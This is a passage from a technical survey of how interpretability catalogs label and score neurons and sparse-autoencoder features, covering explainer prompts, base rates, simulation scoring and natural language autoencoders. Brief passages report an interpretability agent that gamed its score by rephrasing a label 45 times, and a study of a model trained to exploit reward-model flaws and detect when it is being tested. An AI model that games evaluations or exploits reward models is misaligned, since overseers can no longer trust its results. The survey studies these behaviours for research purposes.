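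EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models and tools, also trained SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B* page lists them next to Llama Scope's SAEs for the same model. EleutherAI also published its labelling and scoring code and a small dashboard for browsing the results. It estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods. The lower cost makes it practical to label nearly every feature in a catalog.

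Some builders still catalog neurons instead. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce released labels for every neuron of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained an explainer with only 8 billion parameters to keep the cost of labeling low. Its labels scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures.

Interest in neurons revived in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, an ICML paper that year, reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement test. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published an atlas of neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* and argued that most researchers had given up on neurons too soon.

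The day before, Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, had announced the addition of 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million labels from the research community. Even if all of these labels are for the new neurons, they cover at most 15% of those neurons. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists more than 36,000 attention heads, the components through which a model moves information between tokens.

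*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also illustrates OpenAI's point about labels. It describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that raises the probability of "John" on two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's Transluce label does not mention "John", so someone who read only the label would have no reason to connect the two.

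### How the corpus shapes the record

A catalog can only contain passages from the corpus that its builder chose. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, measured how much this matters for two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. They ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a collection of web text, through the model in passages of 256 tokens. They then tried longer passages and a different corpus, the Pile, which is closer to the data used to train the SAEs. The shares below are averages across layers:

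| Features in SAE | Corpus | Passage length | Active at most 200 times | Never active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | 30% | 15% |
| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 tokens | not reported | 5% |
| 131,000 | The Pile | 256 tokens | 15% | 1% |
| 16,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | about 10% | not reported |

For an SAE with 131,000 features, a catalog based on the first row would have no examples for 15% of them, or almost 20,000. A catalog of the same features based on the Pile would lack examples for only about 1,300. More features are rarely active in the larger SAE than in the smaller one, and Paulo and colleagues suggest this is because the larger SAE has learned more features specific to certain datasets.

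The effect of passage length is a concern for Neuronpedia because its Gemma 2 pages use passages of only 128 tokens. The Pile is a better match for those SAEs, so the share of features without examples may still be small. But ten million tokens is two to three times as much text as most of the Neuronpedia pages above use. At the same rate, a feature that is active at most 200 times in ten million tokens would be active at most about 63 times in 3.1 million.

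A catalog can also miss a rare feature by chance. If a feature has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being active at each token, the probability that it is never active in 3.1 million tokens is about e⁻³·¹, or 4.5%. In practice, a feature's activations tend to cluster in the same documents, which makes a sample more likely to miss them all.

Automated labelling can produce a label for a feature even when there are almost no activations to describe. On Neuronpedia, the label "questions starting with 'How.'" belongs to a feature with an activation frequency of 0.000%. That figure is rounded and based on 3.1 million tokens, so the feature was active on at most 15 of them. Another feature's label on Neuronpedia is the explainer's remark that the "neuron" had not been active in any of the examples.

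The corpus can also affect what a label describes. A GPT-2 Small feature on Neuronpedia is labeled "JavaScript code snippets for creating image galleries", but the tokens it promotes include "2017", "UK" and "Corbyn", the name of a British politician. OpenWebText consists of scraped web pages, so the feature may respond to British news sites whose pages contained leftover gallery code. The label would then describe an artifact of the scraping. On a corpus of clean news articles, the same feature might have received a label about British politics.

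Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* by running the same model on four datasets. BERT, an earlier Google language model, represents a sentence in its final layer as a list of 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as a neuron and looked at the sentences in each dataset that activated it most strongly.

For neuron 221, the top sentences from 164,246 Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In a Wikipedia dataset, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking out objects such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had seen only one dataset could have written a clear and confident label, but each dataset would have led to a different one.

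Neuron 221 was fairly typical. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined sets of ten top sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 14% of sets of ten random sentences. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

The researchers repeated the exercise with random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of the 768 numbers. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of these directions. Nothing in BERT's training singles out a random direction, so a coherent set of top sentences is poor evidence that a unit represents the property those sentences share.

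Bolukbasi and colleagues offer two main explanations besides annotator mistakes. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest in any direction are likely to resemble each other. The four datasets also occupy regions of BERT's space that are distinct enough that a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The furthest sentences in a given direction therefore come from a different cluster in each dataset.

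Some relationships did hold in more than one dataset. In 23% to 30% of the word and neuron pairs tested, the word became steadily more or less common within a single dataset as the neuron's activation rose. In 7.4% of pairs, the relationship was steady in both the novels and the question-answering data from Wikipedia.

These findings may not carry over fully to SAE features. BERT's 768 numbers are nearly always nonzero, whereas a sparse feature is inactive on most text, which limits how many unrelated things it can respond to. A mixed corpus also helps guard against the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses the Pile to study neurons that predict particular next tokens, and each neuron's top passages came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still arise if a neuron's strongest activations all came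 from one kind of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, but each of the Neuronpedia pages described above uses a single corpus or mixture.

### The missing contexts

A catalog page gives a feature's activation frequency and examples of contexts in which it is active. It seldom gives any information about contexts in which the feature is inactive, so readers can't tell how often the labelled property occurred there. For example, a page for the feature Chanin and colleagues studied, which is labelled as detecting words that start with S, could list hundreds of such words without showing that the feature is inactive on "short".

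Most of the gap comes down to one number, the base rate of the labelled property. Let a be the activation frequency, r the recall of the label and b the base rate. Then:

precision = r × a / b

selectivity = [r / (1 − r)] / [b / (1 − b)]

The catalog supplies a. A researcher can estimate r by checking a random sample of activating contexts against the label. Using only the strongest examples would often overestimate r, because they often fit the label much better than the rest, as with the Arabic feature of Bricken and colleagues. Finding the base rate b requires searching the whole corpus, or a random sample of it, for contexts that fit the label.

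Suppose the label "references to density" has a recall of 0.80 for the density feature. If the label applies to 0.4% of all tokens, the selectivity is about 1,000 and the precision is 0.77. If it applies to 4%, the selectivity is 96 and the precision is 0.08. The feature's page would look the same in both cases. Activity would be strong evidence that the label applies in either case, but inactivity would be informative only in the first.

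BrainMap avoids this gap because it assigns codes to experiments, not to brain regions. Activation catalogs instead label each feature and have no codes for the texts. Measuring base rates for 50 million labels would require comparing each label with a large sample of ordinary text. A sample of 10,000 tokens would contain only about two examples of a property that occurs in one token in 5,000.

Visitors can fill in a little of the bottom row themselves. Neuronpedia's guide *SAE Features* explains that they can type new text into a feature's page and see where the feature is active. Someone who suspects that the density feature misses some mentions of density can test a few sentences that mention it. A few invented sentences can turn up counterexamples but can't show how common those are.

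Researchers can do better for a single property if they have texts already sorted by that property. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons partly by their top passages and automated labels, then tested them as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches by keyword or similarity, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Researchers need both harmful and harmless texts for a test like this, so they can count the harmful texts that fail to activate a neuron and the harmless ones that activate it.

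## How a language model writes a label for a feature

Most catalog builders label a feature by giving a language model, called the explainer, a few dozen passages on which the feature was active and asking what the passages have in common. They usually give it no passages on which the feature was inactive, so the explainer writes the label without evidence from the contexts that the catalog page omits.

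### The explainer's prompt

Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as their explainer. They instructed it to write a short description of the patterns in the marked words and not to list possible interpretations. After these instructions, the prompt contains 40 passages of 32 tokens each, or 1,280 tokens of text per feature. Double angle brackets mark the tokens on which the feature was active, and a list after each passage gives the activation at each marked token.

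The prompt also includes worked examples. In one, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The activations in the first phrase are 5 for "over", 6 for "the" and 9 for "moon". The answer given is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

In 2023, OpenAI instead gave GPT-4 a list of tokens, one per line, with an activation next to each. Choi and colleagues, who found that explainers struggled with this format, also marked the active tokens within the text.

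Other changes to the prompt made little difference. Paulo and colleagues compared prompts by fuzzing and detection, which test whether a scorer can use the label to recognise correctly marked tokens and activating passages, respectively. Chance is 0.5 on both, and random labels had a median of 0.51. Leaving out the activation strengths lowered the median fuzzing score from 0.76 to 0.75. Asking the explainer to reason step by step took longer and didn't help. Showing the explainer ten passages gave a median of 0.73, forty gave 0.76 and sixty gave 0.75.

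### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that "stop" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus: 60 times after "don't", 40 times after "won't" and 900 times elsewhere. The feature is active on 100 of these occurrences, and three possible labels compare as follows:

| Label | Occurrences it fits | Recall | Precision |
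|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first label is too broad and the second too narrow, but an explainer could write either one even if it summarised its examples correctly. If it sees only the strongest activations, and these all follow "don't", the narrow label fits every example. If it sees the full range of activations but no passage where "stop" leaves the feature inactive, the broad label fits every example.

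The two mistakes affect reverse inference differently. Someone who uses the broad label to infer "stop" from an active feature will always be right, but will miss any negation before the word. Someone who uses the narrow label to infer "don't stop" will be wrong 40% of the time.

### Strong and weak examples

Paulo and colleagues tested three ways of choosing the explainer's passages, using more than 500 features. They scored each label on 100 passages where the feature was active, ten from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 100 where it was inactive. The median scores were:

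| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random sample of all activations | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Labels based on the strongest activations ruled out passages where the feature was inactive better than labels based on the whole range of activations, but they missed more weak activations. One such label described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given passages from the whole range, the explainer added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95, and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93.

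Sampling from the whole range can also hide a clear pattern. For another feature, the strongest passages led to a label about food, leftovers and eating, which scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. A random sample led to a label about tokens near "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity", which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than chance.

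The overall advantage of broad sampling is small compared with the differences between features. For labels based on the strongest activations, the middle half of fuzzing scores ran from 0.64 to 0.83. The test also somewhat favours broad sampling, because it draws passages from the whole range of activations. EleutherAI, which had found the same pattern in GPT-2, points out that matching the passages used for labelling to those used for testing should raise scores.

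Still, the whole range of activations is the right test for anyone who wants to interpret a feature whenever it is active. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, report that weaker activations make up more than 98% of the total and look much noisier than the strongest ones.

### Explainer size and cost

Larger explainers write better labels, but only up to a point. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, the median fuzzing score was 0.70 for labels from Llama 3.1 8B, 0.76 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Labels that a person wrote for 100 features also had a median of 0.75. The researchers had not adapted their prompt to Claude, so Claude might have scored higher with a different one.

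A single prompt per feature is cheap. Methods that write and test many candidate labels cost hundreds or thousands of times as much:

| Method | Cost per million units |
|---|---|
| One prompt, GPT-4o mini (EleutherAI, July 2024) | $160 |
| One prompt, Llama 3.1 70B (Paulo and colleagues) | $200 |
| One prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (EleutherAI, July 2024) | $3,400 |
| Best of many candidates (Choi and colleagues) | $46,000 |
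| Agent that runs experiments (Parkhamchuk and Payne) | $390,000 to $1.7 million |

The last two rows scale up costs of $0.046 per neuron and $0.39 to $1.70 per feature.

### Revising labels against counterexamples

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the standard method's labels for the first 50 features of a Gemma Scope SAE and judged that 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the input to features that are easier to understand by their effect on the output. Three were unclear or too long, including an 89-word label that the researchers replaced with one of 14 words. Two were false, including "short substrings" for a feature that is active on tokens ending in "u". The sample is small and the researchers used their own criteria, but the failures suggest that better sampling alone would not be enough.

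One remedy is to look for cases that contradict a label and then revise it. OpenAI's researchers tested revision in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the 2023 paper behind their GPT-2 catalog. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use "close negatives", non-activating sentences chosen for their similarity to activating ones. For the "stop" feature, a close negative could be "please stop here", which would rule out the broad label. Their explainer writes each label as a set of components and refines it over several rounds. They report that both the format and the revisions improved the labels, and that close negatives exposed biases in existing methods.

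Parkhamchuk and Payne's explainer, an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can also write its own test sentences, change one element at a time and look for cases that contradict its current hypothesis. For example, it used sentences about music videos to show that one feature responds to recorded evidence, not to the word "video" in general. It also corrected a label that attributed a feature's activity to the preposition "on" instead of to nouns related to television.

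On 27 features, however, the agent's labels averaged 81.6%, slightly below the standard method's 83.8%. The agent often tried to raise the score instead of testing its hypotheses. In one run, it rephrased a label 45 times and gained 2% without investigating the feature further. Labels by human experts, who had the same kinds of tools, averaged only 67.6%, although Parkhamchuk and Payne considered them more accurate. These scores therefore don't establish whether the agent's labels were better.

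### Training an explainer

Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons, varying the passages and the worked example in the prompt. They scored every label by simulation, in which a scorer predicts the activation at each token from the label, and fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the highest-scoring labels. The fine-tuned model then wrote 25 labels for each neuron in the catalog, and they kept the best one.

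Candidate labels for the same neuron can score very differently. Choi and colleagues show five labels for one neuron. Four of them, including "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth, which listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86. Catalog builders who request only one label for this neuron could easily get one of the four low-scoring ones.

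The catalog's labels scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for the human expert's. The 8-billion-parameter explainer, which learned from labels for 8,000 neurons, scored higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini. But the explainers saw only the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, and the test used 20 more such passages and only 5 random ones, so a label that was too narrow would score only slightly lower. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron's weaker activations sometimes matter to the behaviour under study.

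*SAEExplainer* (2026) uses activations to guide how it trains its explainer, and gives two examples of improved labels. Neuronpedia labeled one feature as web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature. The trained explainer labeled it as the Dart programming language, and texts written to fit this label activated it strongly. A baseline label described another feature as third-person singular verbs, while the trained explainer labeled it as "Hates" in film titles.

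### Several labels for one feature

A single label can't describe a neuron that responds to several unrelated things without becoming vague or leaving some of them out. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that writes five:

1. A program collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a neuron's or feature's activation distribution, spread evenly across that range.
2. Another model turns each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a clustering algorithm sorts the passages into five groups.
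3. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 strongest passages in each group and writes a label for the group.

OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly responding to a single thing, but PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns.

To check the labels, the researchers generated texts that fit each one and compared them with control texts. They measured the probability that a text fitting the label activates the neuron more than a control text does, so 0.5 is chance. In GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five labels averaged 0.85, and the average across all five was 0.65. When the researchers assigned labels to neurons at random, the best of five still averaged 0.65, while the average across all five fell to 0.52. Much of the best label's advantage over 0.5 therefore comes from having five attempts. The averages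 across all five labels don't have this problem, and they suggest that a typical label is informative but fairly weak.

PRISM always makes five groups, so a neuron with one meaning gets five similar labels. It uses the similarity between labels to estimate how many different things the neuron responds to. It still samples only the top of the activation distribution, so it could miss a meaning that occurs mainly at weaker activations.

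### Labels from effects on output

Some features are active on text with no obvious pattern but have a clear effect on the model's next token. EleutherAI describes one that was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks. The explainer model found no pattern in the passages. When it was also given the tokens that the feature promotes, including "her", "she" and "herself", it revised its label to mention female pronouns.

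*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes a 2025 method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that similarly adds promoted tokens to the explainer's evidence. The PRISM paper reports that Gur-Arieh and colleagues got their best results on a test of input descriptions by combining several kinds of description. Output evidence such as promoted tokens can thus complement passages.

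Paulo and colleagues also tried having the explainer label a feature from its effects instead of its usual pattern of activity. They cut off ten passages at the first token where the feature was active, increased its activation there, and recorded which next tokens became more likely. The explainer saw only the passages and these tokens. In the prompt's worked example, the tokens are mostly numbers, such as "4", "10" and "40", and the answer is "numbers".

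This produced useful labels for many features that had low fuzzing scores. One such feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. Such a label may be accurate without helping much with reverse inference from text. "Promotes words about reputation" describes the feature's effect when active, but does not directly estimate how often a passage about reputation activates it.

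### Labels from weights

Liu and Deng compare a feature's encoder weights with the model's vector for each input token to find which tokens would tend to activate the feature. They also list the tokens the feature promotes, as catalog pages do. Neither step uses passages or an explainer. One feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B promotes tokens such as "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

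A feature counts as "semantic" if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, 24% of features met all three criteria when judged by the tokens they promote, as did 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These shares depend on the thresholds. Liu and Deng set the thresholds at the median of one layer and checked them by hand. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost zero in the first layers to more than half in the last.

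Liu and Deng then set 100 semantic features per layer to zero and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. The change was larger than for a matched non-semantic feature in 88% to 100% of pairs. This is good evidence that the token lists reflect real effects. But a list of tokens can't express most contexts. For the "stop" feature, the list might include several forms of "stop" without the "don't" or "won't" that has to come before them.

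Many features that fail the criteria still have a role. Some strongly affect which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. Liu and Deng argue that a description of the text that activates such a feature leaves out its main function.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a Gemma 3 model to label features from their decoder directions. They train it on 12,000 to 48,000 features with labels from Neuronpedia, after filtering out poor ones. To get a label, they add a feature's decoder direction to the model's internal state while the model reads a fixed request for an explanation. They can then label a new feature without running a corpus through a model.

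Meng and colleagues then compared its labels with catalog labels. For 1,000 unseen features whose Neuronpedia labels met a strict quality standard, labels from the best version of the 27-billion-parameter model agreed with the catalog's in 56% of cases. Labels from the 1-billion-parameter model agreed in 4% to 17% of cases, depending on the layer and the amount of training data. They acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove a label is correct, because the catalog labels are also summaries of activating passages. The method is probably more useful for saving computation than for correcting the catalog, since it learns from the catalog's labels and may reproduce their mistakes.

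### Describing a whole activation

Unlike the methods above, which describe one neuron or feature at a time, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes all of a layer's activity at one token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* notes that Slava Chalnev invented the method independently.

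An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the list of activations h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original list. Training rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

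FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average of h over the corpus. A reconstructor that always output h̄ would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1.

This objective does not require the description to be readable or true. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on ordinary summaries of the text up to the token, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowers the FVE only slightly, so the two copies probably do not rely on a hidden code.

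In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activity. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with a word such as "mouse" or "house". This is evidence that the description captured something the model used, though it doesn't show that every claim in it was true.

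Many claims in the descriptions are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose. A description can also help to recover an activation without explaining the model's behaviour, a criticism that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes in its title.

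Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the NLA with SAE features in two ways. In the first comparison, the features generally supported the NLA's descriptions, but agreement was hard to measure because the descriptions were often more specific. In the second, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that the researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause of the model's behavior without seeing the training data, while access to an SAE did not reliably help. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for reward-model bias. However, the NLA had an advantage because it began as a copy of the model under investigation and so already contained some of its knowledge.

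Neuronpedia offers NLAs for several open models alongside its feature pages. An NLA has no fixed list of features, so it has no activation frequencies or stored passages to check. Researchers can instead count how often its descriptions mention a process in different situations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for Claude's awareness of being tested, using descriptions at 50 random tokens per transcript. At least one description mentioned a test in 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 actual evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had such a description. The comparison covers both kinds of context needed to estimate selectivity, but nobody could directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested.

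## Simulation scoring

A label can sound convincing and still describe a feature badly. Simulation scoring lets researchers test labels without reading thousands of passages. A language model called the scorer reads only the label and some new text, and predicts how active the neuron or feature is at each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) calls their approach the dominant framework for automated interpretability. Researchers also use such scores to choose between candidate labels. For example, *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a polysemantic neuron's activity into components and looks for the label that best predicts each one on new text.

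### Predictions and correlation

The scorer's prompt explains that each neuron looks for something in a short document, that activations run from 0 to 10, and that most of them are 0. On this scale, 10 is a neuron's strongest activation, and negative activations count as 0. The prompt then gives some worked examples for other neurons, followed by the label and a passage.

Let aᵢ be the true activation at token i, and let sᵢ be the scorer's prediction. The score is the Pearson correlation coefficient:

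r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here ā and s̄ are the averages of the true and predicted values, and each sum runs over every token in the test passages. A score of 1 means the predictions have a perfect linear relationship with the true values and rise as they rise, 0 means the two have no linear relationship, and −1 means the relationship is perfectly linear but the predictions fall as the true values rise.

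Suppose a test consists of ten tokens:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scorer is nearly right about token 4, but it predicts an activation at token 6 that doesn't occur and misses the one at token 9. The averages are 1.4 and 1.0. The numerator is 42 and the two sums in the denominator are 80.4 and 48, so the score is 42 / √(80.4 × 48), or about 0.68.

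Changing the predictions at tokens 6 and 9 shows what each mistake costs:

| Prediction at token 6 (true value 0) | Prediction at token 9 (true value 6) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.68 |

Taken separately, the miss lowers the score by 0.22 and the false alarm lowers it by 0.06. The false alarm has a smaller effect only because the scorer predicted a 3. A prediction of 6 would have lowered the score by 0.21, almost as much as the miss. The formula therefore penalises both kinds of mistake, as long as the test passages include places where the scorer could make them.

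Correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale of the predictions. Halving every prediction would leave the score unchanged, so a high score doesn't mean that the predicted strengths are right in absolute terms.

### Reading predictions from probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Instead of taking the most probable number as the prediction, Bills and colleagues' method takes an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by their probabilities:

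s = Σ k × P(k) / Σ P(k)

Suppose the scorer gives a probability of 0.5 to "0", 0.2 to "6", 0.2 to "7" and 0.1 to "8". The most probable number is 0, but the prediction is the expected value, 3.4, which reflects the scorer's uncertainty about whether the neuron is active.

The method has two main variants. In the all-at-once variant, the prompt lists the passage with one token per line and the word "unknown" in place of each activation. The scorer computes next-token probabilities at every position as it processes the prompt, so a program can look up the probabilities of "0" to "10" just before each "unknown" without the scorer generating any text. In the worked examples, actual activations replace "unknown" partway through a passage, which makes a number a plausible continuation on any line.

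The token-by-token variant uses a separate prompt for each token. Each prompt contains the text up to that token, and the model returns one number. A passage of 64 tokens takes 64 prompts instead of one, which is much slower.

Both variants need access to the scorer's probabilities, which many AI companies don't provide. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, could not use GPT-4 as their scorer for this reason and used GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct instead. A scorer can also write out its predictions as ordinary text. In one version, it copies the passage with a number after each token. If the copy doesn't match the original, the program sets every prediction to 0, so a copying mistake can make a good label look bad.

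*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) asks Gemini Flash for a list of numbers from 0 to 10. The paper describes these as predictions for each token, but its prompt asks how strongly the feature would activate on each text. Predicting one number per text is easier because the scorer doesn't have to identify which word activates the feature. Simulation scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

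Simulation is also expensive. Neuronpedia put the cost of scoring one label with GPT-4 at about 30 cents, for 20 passages of 64 tokens each. At that price, scoring one label for each of the 307,200 neurons in OpenAI's catalog would cost about $92,000.

To reduce the computation needed, Choi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to output a value directly at each token, which shortened the prompts and let them use a smaller model. They had few labels that they knew to be accurate, so they first trained a scorer on randomly chosen labels, used it to pick the best of several labels for each neuron in a new set, and trained the final scorer on those. The final scorer may therefore have inherited some of the first one's biases.

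### Strong passages and random passages

The most direct test of a label would use random passages from the corpus, because the score would then reflect how often the feature is active and how often the label applies. But most neurons and features are rarely active. Ten random passages of 64 tokens contain 640 tokens. If a feature is active at one token in 5,000, the chance that it is inactive at all 640 is about 88%, assuming its activations are independent. When the feature is inactive at all of them, the true values are all zero and the correlation is undefined.

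In *Automated Interpretability*, their notes on the 2023 paper and related work, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give this as the main reason the paper also reported "top-and-random" scores, which were calculated on the passages with the strongest activations together with a random sample. The other reason they give is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short label could predict all of their activity. A test that concentrates on strong activations can show how well the method would work if researchers found units without this problem.

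The usual top-and-random test uses five top-activating passages and five random ones. The top passages test whether the label fits the neuron's strongest activations. The random passages are meant to catch labels that are too broad, but they can only do this if they contain text that fits the label without activating the neuron.

The "stop" feature from the previous section shows how much this matters. Suppose the corpus has 10 million tokens, including 1,000 occurrences of "stop". The feature is active on the 100 that follow "don't" or "won't". Five random passages contain 320 tokens, so the chance that they include none of the other 900 occurrences is about 97%. Suppose also that the five strong passages contain one "stop" each, three after "don't" and two after "won't". If all true and predicted activations are either 0 or 1, the scores are:

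| Label | Whole corpus | Five strong and five random passages |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The broad label has by far the lowest score on the whole corpus, but on the ten passages it ties with the correct label and beats the narrow one. EleutherAI likewise criticizes simulation scoring as biased toward recall, noting that a scorer could mark "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation.

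Bills's team knew that labels could be too broad. The paper's list of contributions credits Leo Gao with first noticing this problem and with discovering a "don't stop" neuron.

Researchers also have to choose which tokens to score. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies models that process both images and text. It scores visual neurons only on image tokens, because these neurons do not respond to text. For neurons that respond to both, it calculates separate correlations for images and text, then averages them.

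### The findings of 2023

In the 2023 paper, OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer. The catalog's low scores suggest that most of the labels predicted little of their neurons' activity. OpenAI described most of the roughly 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 as "not very interesting". Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers.

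Scores generally fell with depth. Atkinson and Feucht report an average top-and-random score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10 of 48. Scores also fell sharply as the models being explained got larger. Scores rose slowly as explainers improved, but GPT-4 still wrote worse labels than people did. Larger scorers predicted better, but still not as well as people.

Lee and colleagues used GPT-4 and OpenAI's original prompt to write new labels for random GPT-2 XL neurons. The labels scored an average of 0.12 with GPT-3.5 as the scorer. For a sample of neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's catalog, the new labels averaged only 0.23. The weaker scorer probably explains part of this drop. Choosing neurons for their high scores also selects some whose original scores were high by chance.

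The paper's researchers compared the score with two other measures. For ablation scoring, they replaced a neuron's activations with the scorer's predictions, ran the rest of the model, and measured how much its output changed:

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the neuron's average activation)

They measured the change as the average Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. An ablation score of 1 means that the predictions preserve the model's output as well as the true activations do, and a score of 0 means that they do no better than a constant. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the team found correlation a reasonable substitute and mostly used it because ablation scoring takes a lot of compute.

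The team also compared the scores with people's preferences, because a label could, in principle, help the scorer predict activity in a way that makes no sense to a human reader. People preferred labels with higher scores.

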